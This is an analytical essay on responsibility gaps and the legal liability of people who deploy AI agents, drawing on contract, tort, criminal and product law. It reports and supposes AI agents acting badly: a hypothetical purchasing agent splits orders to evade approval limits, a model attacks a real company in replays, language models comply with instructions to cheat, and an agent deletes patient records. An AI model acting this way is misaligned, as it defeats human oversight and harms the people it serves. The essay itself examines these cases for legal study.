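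This does not refute Königs, who defines a gap without assuming that anyone ought to be responsible. He also anticipates the objection in a footnote, where he says that if "gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, then his claim is that there are no gaps. Some absences are not problematic. Nobody is responsible for a storm, for example, and we do not think that responsibility is missing. The disagreement is therefore about which absences are problematic, and a definition cannot settle that.

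Champagne's more substantial argument concerns truly autonomous robots, which he says do not exist yet. He argues that nobody can "foresee and limit" what such a robot will do, because its actions have no causal connection with its makers' decisions. It would make no difference whether saints or criminals had built it. If that were so, asking engineers to take more care would be pointless. But the AI agents of 2026 are not like this. Anthropic's researchers found that changing a sentence in a model's instructions changed how often it attacked a real company. As long as precautions make harm less likely, people can be to blame for not taking them.

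Demirtas compares AI to an arrow that a soldier shoots into a war zone. If the soldier takes all reasonable precautions and the arrow still kills someone, Demirtas thinks the soldier is not responsible, and that AI is no different. Champagne objects that an arrow does unintended harm only by going astray, whereas an AI system may do harm while working as it should. Champagne is right about this difference. A system that reliably finds ways round obstacles will sometimes get round a safeguard, so it needs precautions that an arrow does not, but it does not follow that no precautions would work.

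How much the remaining gaps matter depends on what people need from responsibility. In the case of the chairs, the firm can pay the supplier and change its software, and little is lost if nobody is at fault. In war, if Sparrow is right, a dead soldier's relatives have a claim to know who decided to kill him and why, and compensation cannot satisfy that claim.

### Vague instructions and deniability

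The debate about responsibility gaps usually concerns people who did not want the harm. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who might want to benefit from wrongdoing without having to ask for it. In the first, 597 participants took a standard honesty test. Each saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so someone who rolled a 2 could gain four cents by reporting a 6.

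The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine report for them:

- With *written rules*, participants stated which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With *example data*, they chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine. The reports in one set were honest, those in another were all sixes, and those in the third were sometimes too high.
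- With a *broad goal*, they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", with five settings in between.

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% among those who gave the machine written rules, 50% with example data and 15% with a broad goal. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half of those offered each method used it, and their honesty rates were very similar.

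Köbis and colleagues explain the results by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. A participant who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly avoid seeing the dishonesty, while one who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details of the lie to the machine. The researchers had expected the two vaguer methods to reduce honesty, but written rules unexpectedly reduced it too. Handing the task to a machine seems to have made cheating easier even when participants had to spell it out.

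These experiments were limited by their small stakes, since participants could earn at most 60 cents from ten rolls. They also measured what participants asked for, not how guilty they felt, so the explanation in terms of moral cost is an inference from the differences between the groups. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they changed the labels on the dial.

The researchers also asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, and the most common answers were accurate. People who choose the examples containing only sixes can therefore be expected to know how the machine will behave, even though they have not written a false report themselves. They could not predict each output, but they could foresee the kind of conduct, and they profited from it. If unpredictability excused everyone who had not specified an act, it would excuse them too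 and reward people for giving vague instructions.

Most people who ask an agent to find the cheapest flight just want a cheap flight. Someone trying to avoid blame could give a broad goal in the same words, so one has to look at what else the person knew and did. A manager who tells Version B to get the chairs by Friday, knows that it tends to avoid approvals, and never opens the log is much harder to excuse than one who forbade it to split orders.

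In a further experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a machine and some for another person. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. When told to cheat fully, three of the four language models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. Many of the human agents instead reported honestly, even though the researchers paid them to comply.

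The percentages are weak evidence about current systems, because the models are now old and explicit prohibitions made them comply less often. But the comparison shows that an employer who replaces a clerk with a machine may lose a check, since a clerk may refuse, or at least question, a dishonest or careless instruction. An employer who removes that check has more reason to take care over what the instruction permits, and a weaker excuse for leaving it vague.

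## Contracts made by machines and whose knowledge counts

Lawyers dealt with unsupervised machines long before systems that learn became a concern. When a ticket machine sells a ticket at midnight, its owner makes a contract, even though nobody on the owner's side knows about the sale. But some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew or intended, so a court may have to decide whose knowledge or intention counts. Deciding this is called attribution, which means legally treating an act or state of mind as a particular person's. In two well-documented judgments, courts have answered the question partly by relying on the claim that machines only follow their programming.

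### A policy backdated by computer

The first is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), from the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. Bockhorst, a driver in Kansas, did not pay his car insurance premium, and his policy lapsed in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and went to tell him about the accident. Dame collected the cheque from the post office at about 1 p.m. and sent it to the regional office, but he did not mention the accident or the time of payment.

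On Monday Dame told a claims adjuster what had happened, and the adjuster told the claims superintendent. Both doubted that Bockhorst was covered, and the superintendent alerted the division that handled policies, which had the cheque processed by computer as usual. The computer had no data about the accident or the time of payment, and it automatically issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on 10 October and told Bockhorst only on 18 November that it would not cover him.

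The trial court held that State Farm had waived its right to refuse cover. Under Kansas law, a party waives a right only by giving it up intentionally, with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm argued on appeal that it had not done so, because its policy division learned of the accident only when it could no longer remove the payment from the computer. It said the reinstatement was therefore the result of the machine's "inexorable processes".

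The appeal court disagreed. Several employees had known about the accident by 6 October, and the court attributed their knowledge to the company as a whole. The reinstatement was also avoidable, since State Farm conceded that nobody would have put the payment into the computer if Dame had mentioned the accident. The court said that if "the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," since a computer operates only on the information and directions that its human programmers supply.

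This is Samuel's argument as a legal rule, but the decision hardly depended on it. State Farm's employees knew about the accident four days before the notice went out and took more than five weeks after that to correct it. Those facts would have counted against the company just as much if a trained model had issued the notice.

The court found an intentional waiver even though nobody at State Farm ever decided to cover Bockhorst. The claims staff knew about the accident, but the computer that reinstated the policy had no record of it. The court attributed both the staff's knowledge and the computer's output to the company, and treated the combination as the company's intention.

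### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In Bockhorst's case, some employees knew the facts. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), programs had made the contracts overnight and no person on either side was aware of them, so the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a party knew in those circumstances.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It also placed most of the standing offers there itself, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this program, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders. By 19 April few offers to trade ether for bitcoin were left. What happened next was automatic:

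1. Quoine's software calculated from the few remaining offers that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral.
2. To repay their loans, it bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. With too few orders to work from, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, which B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written into it.
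4. B2C2's offers became the cheapest left, and the exchange matched them with the forced purchases.

The result was 13 trades at or just under 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible.

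Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a mistake by only one party. At common law in Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside under the more flexible rules of equity if the other party *ought* to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what B2C2 knew or ought to have known.

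### Why the majority looked to the programmer

Four of the five judges rejected the defence. They first considered how the contracts were formed. In an earlier English case, insurers had let software issue policies for them, and those policies bound an insurer even before it knew about them. Likewise, B2C2 and the two customers had contracts even though none of them knew in advance that the trades would happen, or at what price.

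Quoine wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the trades and to ask what they would have known and agreed. The majority called this wholly artificial, because the parties had chosen to deal through deterministic programs and had not kept a right to review the results. It reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer programmed it to do, so a court looking for the knowledge behind the program's output must examine what the programmer knew.

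This creates a timing problem because the programmer usually finishes work long before the other side makes its mistake. Two commentators had objected that a programmer cannot be treated as having known about a mistake that had not yet happened. But they also saw that if only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the doctrine.

The majority answered that the programmer need not foresee the details. The test is whether he wrote the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. His knowledge counts from the time of programming until the contract is made, because otherwise someone who discovered a mistake after writing the program could leave it running to profit from it.

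Boonen passed this test. The trial judge found that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running when the exchange had no usable orders, and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. Boonen thought trades at that price were unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might happen. The majority said that he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm". The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts already existed by then, so what he had realised did not count.

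The majority also held that the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contracts, which was enough to defeat the defence of mistake at common law. The programs had set the price as designed, and the customers were wrong only in assuming that the exchange would not fail. Boonen's knowledge mattered mainly in equity, where the court left open whether a mistake about the surrounding circumstances could count.

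### The dissent

Jonathan Mance agreed that the common law defence failed, but would have let Quoine set the trades aside in equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that the trades resulted from a fundamental error. Boonen evidently thought so when he saw them.

Mance objected that the majority's test requires either prophecy or proof that no trade at the fallback price could ever have an innocent explanation. When people negotiate in person, a court considers the state of the market at the time. If a buyer names a price per pound that makes sense only per piece, a seller who knows the market will realise something is wrong. Mance saw no reason to ignore such evidence because the parties had delegated the work to computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords". Quoine had been careless, but the same failure could have happened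 without carelessness, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable. Nobody suggested that reversing the trades would harm any third party, or harm B2C2 beyond depriving it of a windfall.

The majority's best reply is that traders need to know whether a completed trade is final, and these traders had accepted terms that made it so. Mance's test would also be harder to apply to a price three times the market rate on a volatile day than to one 250 times the market rate. But the majority's test has the awkward effect of making a programmer who sets an extreme price without thinking about when anyone would pay it safer than one who thinks it through. In equity, what he ought to have known also counts, which reduces this advantage, but only if his conduct was also unconscionable. On these facts Mance's result seems fairer, because both Quoine and B2C2 recognised the error by the next day.

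### When no programmer chose the output

The majority reasoned that because B2C2's program was deterministic, it did just what Boonen had programmed it to do. That inference fails for trained systems, since a model can repeat its outputs exactly without anyone having specified them. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had chosen the fallback price himself, cutting it to 50 and then to 10, and could explain why in court. If a trained model had arrived at the same price, its developers could have described its data and tests, but none of them would have had a reason for choosing 10.

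The trial judge had expected this difficulty and wrote that the law would develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". He also contrasted trading software, where the programmer's knowledge is relevant, with a kitchen blender, where the relevant knowledge is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and starts it. An AI agent falls somewhere between the two. An employee tells it what to buy shortly before it buys, as a cook starts a blender, but has much less control over the result than the cook does.

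The majority's test is easier to adapt than its reasoning. The test concerns kinds of mistake rather than particular ones, and it includes what "the person running the algorithm" learns before the contract is made. A court could therefore consider what the firm that deployed an agent knew about how the agent tended to behave. If the firm knows that its agent looks for pricing errors and leaves it running for that reason, the firm is in much the same position as a programmer who wrote code to exploit them.

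The answer is less clear when the only evidence of knowledge is in the agent's own log. An agent may write in its reasoning that a price looks like a mistake, then buy before any person reads the log. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit applied a rule that may help. If someone knows enough that a prudent person would inquire, and could easily have inquired, the law treats them as knowing what they would have found. That rule would cover a manager who notices a suspiciously cheap order and does not open the log, but not a firm where nobody had any reason to look.

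A more radical response is to deny that the user has agreed to anything. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, a law firm's commentary, asks whether it goes too far to attribute intention to a user whose AI sets the terms by its own "judgement". It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. But the seller sees only the order, not the instructions. If vague instructions released the buyer from the contract, a firm could instruct its agent loosely so that it could back out of bad bargains.

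### Rules that bind the user anyway

Legislators have mostly made the user answerable without asking what any programmer knew. The main American example is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The official comments explain that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The word "use" covers a firm that had no part in building its software.

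The drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool that works within its "preset programming". But they thought that computers might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically" by learning and changing their own instructions. They invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly if that happened. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's AI shopping agents can probably bind the people who use them.

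Section 14 removes only the objection that no human looked at the contract. Other law still determines the contract's terms and the effect of most mistakes. The Act does help an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. If the agent gave no chance to correct the error, the individual can get out of the contract by promptly reporting it and returning the goods unused. There is no matching rule for a firm whose own agent makes that error by itself.

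The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed AI directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 and which countries can choose to enact. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the official guide that the text uses the term "automated systems", which can be deterministic or not, and deliberately avoids "autonomous" so as not to imply that such systems have a will of their own. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

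To identify this person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It does not have to establish what anyone was thinking. The drafters considered a rule on state of mind, perhaps one based on how people designed and used the system, but left the matter to judges because existing laws vary so much.

Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party cannot rely on a system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. According to the guide, this article is mainly for AI systems whose output nobody can reliably predict. So the commission could do without the word "autonomous", but it still had to deal with the difference between what a person asks for and what a system does.

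PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that a US federal appeals court held that a person who directs an AI agent into a password-protected website is responsible for the access. The ruling concerns access to computers, not whether a purchase binds the user, but it likewise attributes the agent's act to the person who directed it.

Even with a clear rule of attribution, it can be hard to prove what the user authorised. A shopper who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice within it, as PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out. The open standard it describes records the terms an agent accepts and holds riskier purchases until a person approves them.

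### The chair order under each approach

If the firm refused to pay for the five lots of 100 chairs that Version B, the trained agent, ordered without a manager's approval, it would probably lose under all of these rules. Its complaint is about its own approval policy, not the price or the goods, and the supplier saw five ordinary orders at the normal price. The answer might change under Article 8 if the supplier knew about the £10,000 limit and realised that the order had been split to avoid it.

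The approaches differ if the supplier's pricing software misplaces a decimal point and offers the chairs at £7.80 instead of £78. All 500 chairs then cost £3,900, so even Version A, the table of rules, would buy them without asking a manager. Unlike the customers in Quoine's case, the supplier can argue that it was mistaken about a term of the contract, the price.

| Approach | Five split orders at £78 a chair | 500 chairs at £7.80 each |
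|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* majority | Firm must pay | Sale stands unless someone who programmed or ran the buying system knew of such errors and meant to exploit them |
| *Quoine* dissent | Firm must pay | Supplier can probably escape, since any reasonable buyer would see the error |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Firm must pay, unless other contract law excuses it | Left to the law of mistake |
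| UNCITRAL Model Law with Article 8 | Firm must pay, unless the supplier should have realised that the firm did not expect the split | Supplier can escape if it could not have expected the price and the firm should have known that |

The majority's test is very hard for the supplier to meet. Even if an employee had added a row that made Version A buy at once whenever a price fell by 90%, the employee could say the row was meant to catch clearance sales. With Version B, there may be no such row and no employee to question.

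Article 8 comes closer to Mance's approach. According to UNCITRAL, it is enough that a reasonable person in the firm's situation would have known that the supplier did not expect the price. But nobody at the firm was watching, so a court could find that a reasonable person in its situation would have noticed nothing. The supplier would then be no better off than under the majority's test. Mance avoids this problem by asking what a trader would have thought if he had known what was happening.

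None of these rules determines whether the firm can recover its own losses from the supplier of Version B. The Model Law expressly leaves such claims to other law.

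## Liability for harm and the defence that the AI acted by itself

When a machine contributes to a loss or injury, the victim usually sues under tort law, which makes people compensate others for wrongs such as negligence. To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Claims over defective products can succeed without proof of carelessness, while most crimes require a guilty state of mind. A defendant might respond to any of these claims or charges by saying that the AI acted by itself.

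### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known attempt at this defence is Air Canada's, in its dispute with Jake Moffatt over a bereavement fare. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case in 2024. According to the decision, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes, Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal summarised this broader argument as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A BBC report attributes that claim to the airline itself, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the report in an analysis for California's legislators.

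The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. That argument is about whether a customer was entitled to rely on an answer, and it does not depend on the chatbot's autonomy. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected it and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

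DLA Piper (2026) reports that a defendant in a German case, now on appeal, has also blamed its AI as if it were a third party. English courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot can make a statement on a company's behalf. They would probably reach the same result as Rivers if the company had presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority, according to A&O Shearman's account of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement. That statement is not binding and covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately.

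### Duties, and why nobody is vicariously liable for an AI

Under vicarious liability, an employer normally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The Taskforce concludes that vicarious liability cannot apply to an AI's conduct. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that the doctrine makes one person answer for another person's torts, and an AI is not a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI carelessly.

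Treating an AI as a mere tool can leave victims worse off when the AI replaces a worker, because the people behind it may be liable for less. Suppose a human bookkeeper carelessly gives a client false figures. If the bookkeeper is liable, so is the employer, however well it trained and supervised the bookkeeper. If an AI makes the same mistake, the client may have to show that someone was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the AI.

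The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wondered whether owners of "rogue AI" would argue that the AI had acted outside the scope of its duties, as employers sometimes argue about employees. On the Taskforce's view, English defendants would not need this argument, because they are not vicariously liable for what an AI does.

Some duties remain with a defendant even when someone or something else does the work. A hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is one of these non-delegable duties. A&O Shearman explains that if an NHS trust uses another company's diagnostic AI and a fault in it harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps. Arguing that the AI acted by itself would not defeat the patient's claim. The trust would have to seek a contribution from the developer.

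In other cases, whether a company owes a duty depends mainly on what it could foresee. The developer of a tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool would make dangerous errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe one, because the model has so many possible uses that a particular one may be hard to foresee. This reason concerns the model's generality, not its autonomy. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* adds that, for purely financial loss, the claimant must also show a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility.

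### Reasonable care and foreseeable harm

A court deciding whether a defendant breached a duty considers what people did. It might ask whether they chose a suitable model, whether they tested it properly, and whether they should have used AI for the task at all. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI decision-making, like human decision-making, is inherently imperfect, so some harm is inevitable as the use of AI grows. An error by the system therefore does not prove that anyone was careless.

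It is harder to judge whether a developer took reasonable care when a system's behaviour is learned, because there may be no line of code to criticise. The Taskforce suggests that courts will look at the data developers used and how they tested the outputs. According to Mandagere, it accepts that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. Autonomy can therefore help a defendant at this stage, but only if proper testing would not have revealed the problem.

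The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess, but nobody can find out which. Its makers had designed it to avoid hurting people, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests, so they might argue that the injury was unforeseeable.

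The argument would probably fail, because in negligence, as with moral blame, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and even a very small risk can be foreseeable. A robot that moves around a child's home could obviously hurt the child somehow. But the makers could still win by showing that they took all reasonable precautions and so breached no duty.

The Law Commission thinks this reasoning could make every harm from an unpredictable system foreseeable, since "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". Foreseeability would then no longer distinguish between cases, and the result would depend almost entirely on whether the defendant took enough care. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects developers in the United States to resist by arguing that the specific causal pathway was novel or complex. This argument would work only if courts required people to foresee the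 pathway as well as the kind of harm.

A developer can also foresee more harmful behaviour if it looks harder for it. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to anticipate harmful AI behaviour, because it is often unlike human behaviour, and that the creators who could discover it have little incentive to look. A court can remove much of the advantage of not looking by asking what a reasonable developer would have found. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that after the security incidents of 2026, jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

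The Law Commission worries about "liability gaps", where no person or company is liable for what an AI system did. It thinks these gaps are most likely with highly autonomous and adaptive systems, but notes that the law already leaves some harm without a remedy. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, told the Law Gazette that one possible gap is harm from an AI that someone deployed reasonably and without negligence. The infant's case is an example, at least under the law of negligence.

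### Whether the AI's own act breaks the chain

A claimant usually has to prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. This is difficult if nobody knows why the system acted as it did. If nobody knows because a developer failed to keep records it should have kept, a court may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically. A&O Shearman notes that experts could also run simulations with different inputs or safeguards.

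Anthropic's replays of its security incidents show what such evidence might look like. Claude Opus 4.7 usually attacked the real company in these replays, but never after the operator sent a message forbidding it. A civil court only has to decide what is more likely than not, so it could conclude that a message at that point would have prevented the attack. An AI may be easier to investigate in this respect than a human employee, because investigators can't return a person to the moment before a decision.

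Courts have sometimes relaxed the test where no experiment can settle the matter. In asbestos cases where science could not identify which exposure caused a disease, English courts accepted proof that the defendant had materially increased the risk. They have not applied this exception outside personal injury. The Taskforce's final statement adds that a material contribution by each party may be enough where several parties' breaches combined to cause one harm, as Mishcon de Reya explains.

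Even when the defendant's conduct helped to cause the harm, a later event can "break the chain" of legal causation. The maker of a knife is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision comes between the sale and the wound. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024) points out that if an AI's decision had the same effect, people could avoid liability by using AI.

The Taskforce prefers to compare an autonomous AI to a child. A child's act, even a deliberate one, usually does not break the chain of causation, so an adult who carelessly leaves a loaded gun within a child's reach may be liable for what happens. The draft statement also discussed whether an AI learning new behaviour might count as an intervening act, as an extreme natural event sometimes does. According to HSF Kramer, it said courts would be slow to accept this because policy favours finding somebody liable.

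The final statement therefore treats misuse and autonomous action differently. A developer is unlikely to be liable if a criminal misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse it should have prevented. But it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm the AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A criminal who misuses a model can be held responsible, but when the model acts by itself, there may be no one besides the developer whose decision led to the harm, and the user may have had little chance to intervene. This is why more autonomy can shift liability towards developers rather than excusing them.

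Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) discusses that conclusion under causation, but a claimant in negligence must also prove duty and breach. A careful developer would therefore not become liable just because its system acted without supervision. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also acknowledges that at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable unless tort law develops further. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, likewise counts highly autonomous systems among the most difficult cases.

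### California's one-sentence bar

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prohibits this defence by adding section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Baker Botts gives the section's starting date as 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence about the fault of any other person or entity.

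Legislators added those exceptions after complaints from industry. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill would exclude arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risked creating strict liability. The committee replied in its analysis that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed "a theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California and that would probably fail.

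In June 2025 TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce raised a more limited objection with the Senate Judiciary Committee. They understood the bill's aim, but feared that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The enacted exceptions cover the same three subjects. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, told the governor in its letter *Request for Signature* (2025) that the Senate's amendments had removed the opposition.

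The amendments also narrowed the bill. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee had expected defendants to argue that an AI acted unforeseeably, and had described this as "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but the enacted text permits that argument. If an agent deletes a clinic's patient records, for example, its developer may not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but may still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen the deletion, and use the same logs to prove it.

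The bar still has some effect when the other defences are weak. If the developer had seen the agent delete files in testing, it could hardly argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, and the bar would stop it from arguing instead that the agent acted by itself. The exception for other people's fault also gives a defendant no obvious way to have a jury assign part of the blame to the AI, which has no money to pay its share. Few courts would have allowed that even without the bar, since the AI is not a person.

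It is less clear whether a defendant may argue that the AI's decision was an intervening cause. A court could treat this argument as a version of the prohibited defence, or admit it as evidence relevant to causation. If courts admitted it even where the AI's conduct was foreseeable, the prohibition would have little effect. It would make more sense to let defendants show that the conduct was unforeseeable, but not to let them argue that the AI's choice broke the chain of causation merely because the AI made it.

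The Children's Advocacy Institute compares the bar on this defence to the rule that a negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot blame the dog. The comparison fits the final text well, because the victim must still prove that the owner was negligent. The institute also expects the bar to prevent motions and appeals over an undecided point. This may be its main practical benefit, if the exceptions don't produce just as many motions.

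No court appears to have applied the section in a published ruling yet, and plaintiffs have made progress without it. Jones Walker describes an American case in which the court let several claims over an AI system proceed, based on allegations about its design, its human-like features and the foreseeability of harm. The court did not need to find that the system had intentions. Mandagere reports that in *Raine v OpenAI*, a pending California case, the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. The section would still allow that answer, which concerns the product's safety and the cause of the death and does not depend on ChatGPT having acted by itself.

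### Defective products that keep learning

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable however careful it was. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer therefore has no defence in saying that the AI acted by itself. That argument may even help the claimant, since a robot that acts by itself and injures children is probably less safe than people are entitled to expect.

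In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this kind of liability for death, personal injury and some property damage. It covers AI built into a physical product but probably not AI supplied only as software. The infant in the Law Commission's example might therefore have a claim under the Act even if nobody was negligent. If the same AI had given a parent dangerous advice through an app, the Act would probably not apply. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, including its treatment of software.

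The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to new products from 9 December 2026, extends its liability rules by treating software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. A manufacturer that argues its product learned the harmful behaviour after it was sold may therefore be supporting the claimant's case.

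Unpredictability can still help a manufacturer under the directive. A manufacturer can generally escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may limit this defence. The defence is harder to establish than ordinary unforeseeability, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether a reasonable manufacturer would have noticed it. Mishcon de Reya notes that the EU has dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive.

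### Crimes and the missing state of mind

The claim that an AI acted by itself helps defendants most in criminal law, where they can use it to show that no person had the required state of mind. California's bar on this defence applies only to civil claims, and CMS's *UKJT consultation* makes clear that the Taskforce's statement is also limited to private law.

The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that people are more likely to invest if it makes false statements about the company's products, and it sends such statements without anyone checking them. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly to induce someone to enter certain agreements. The AI cannot commit this crime because it is not a legal person. The company can, but a court would generally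 have to attribute a human's state of mind to it, and no human knew about the statements.

Recklessness is a more promising basis for a charge, because it requires only that someone was aware of a risk and took it unreasonably. The risk of false statements might have seemed remote when the company installed the system. But if an investor later complained, and a director read the complaint and left the system running unchecked, the director would know of the risk, and taking it would be much harder to justify. The fact that the system wrote the statements by itself would then be no excuse.

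Deceit, a civil wrong, raises a similar problem. Freshfields reports that a developer or user commits it through a chatbot only if they either intended the false output or were reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. They need not have reviewed the particular statement. A seller who sets a chatbot to promise whatever closes the sale could therefore be liable for deceit over promises they never read.

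A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes treating an AI's actions as those of whoever deployed it. Where liability depends on intent, courts would ask whether the AI had the required intent, even if nobody at the company did. This would close the gap in the investor case, but courts would have to decide what an AI intends, and the facts may not settle that. The rule would also be much harder to justify for criminal liability than for compensation, since courts could then convict people who had done nothing wrong.

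### The chair order in negligence and strict liability

Suppose the manager would have refused the order for 500 chairs because the office that wanted them was about to close. Version B, the trained agent, split the order, so the manager never saw it. The firm owes the supplier £39,000 and can resell the chairs for £15,000, so it loses £24,000. It wants to recover this loss from Version B's developer.

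If the developer promised in its contract with the firm that Version B would respect approval limits, it has broken that promise, however carefully it tested the agent. But if the firm bought Version B from a reseller and has no contract with the developer, its claim against the developer has to rely on negligence.

Because the loss is purely financial, the firm must first show that the developer assumed responsibility towards it. That is plausible if the developer advertised Version B as an agent that follows a customer's approval rules, but much less plausible if the developer only supplied a general-purpose model that another company turned into a purchasing agent. The firm must then prove a lack of care, for example that the developer never tested Version B on orders it could split. Causation is fairly simple, because the manager would have stopped the purchase. If the manager would instead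 have approved it, the split would have made no difference and the claim would fail.

The developer cannot defeat the claim by pointing out that nobody told Version B to split the order. Agents are known to get round approval limits, so this kind of failure was foreseeable. The developer would do better to argue that the firm was itself careless. If the firm ignored a warning to add up orders placed with the same supplier, a court might hold it one quarter to blame and reduce its damages from £24,000 to £18,000.

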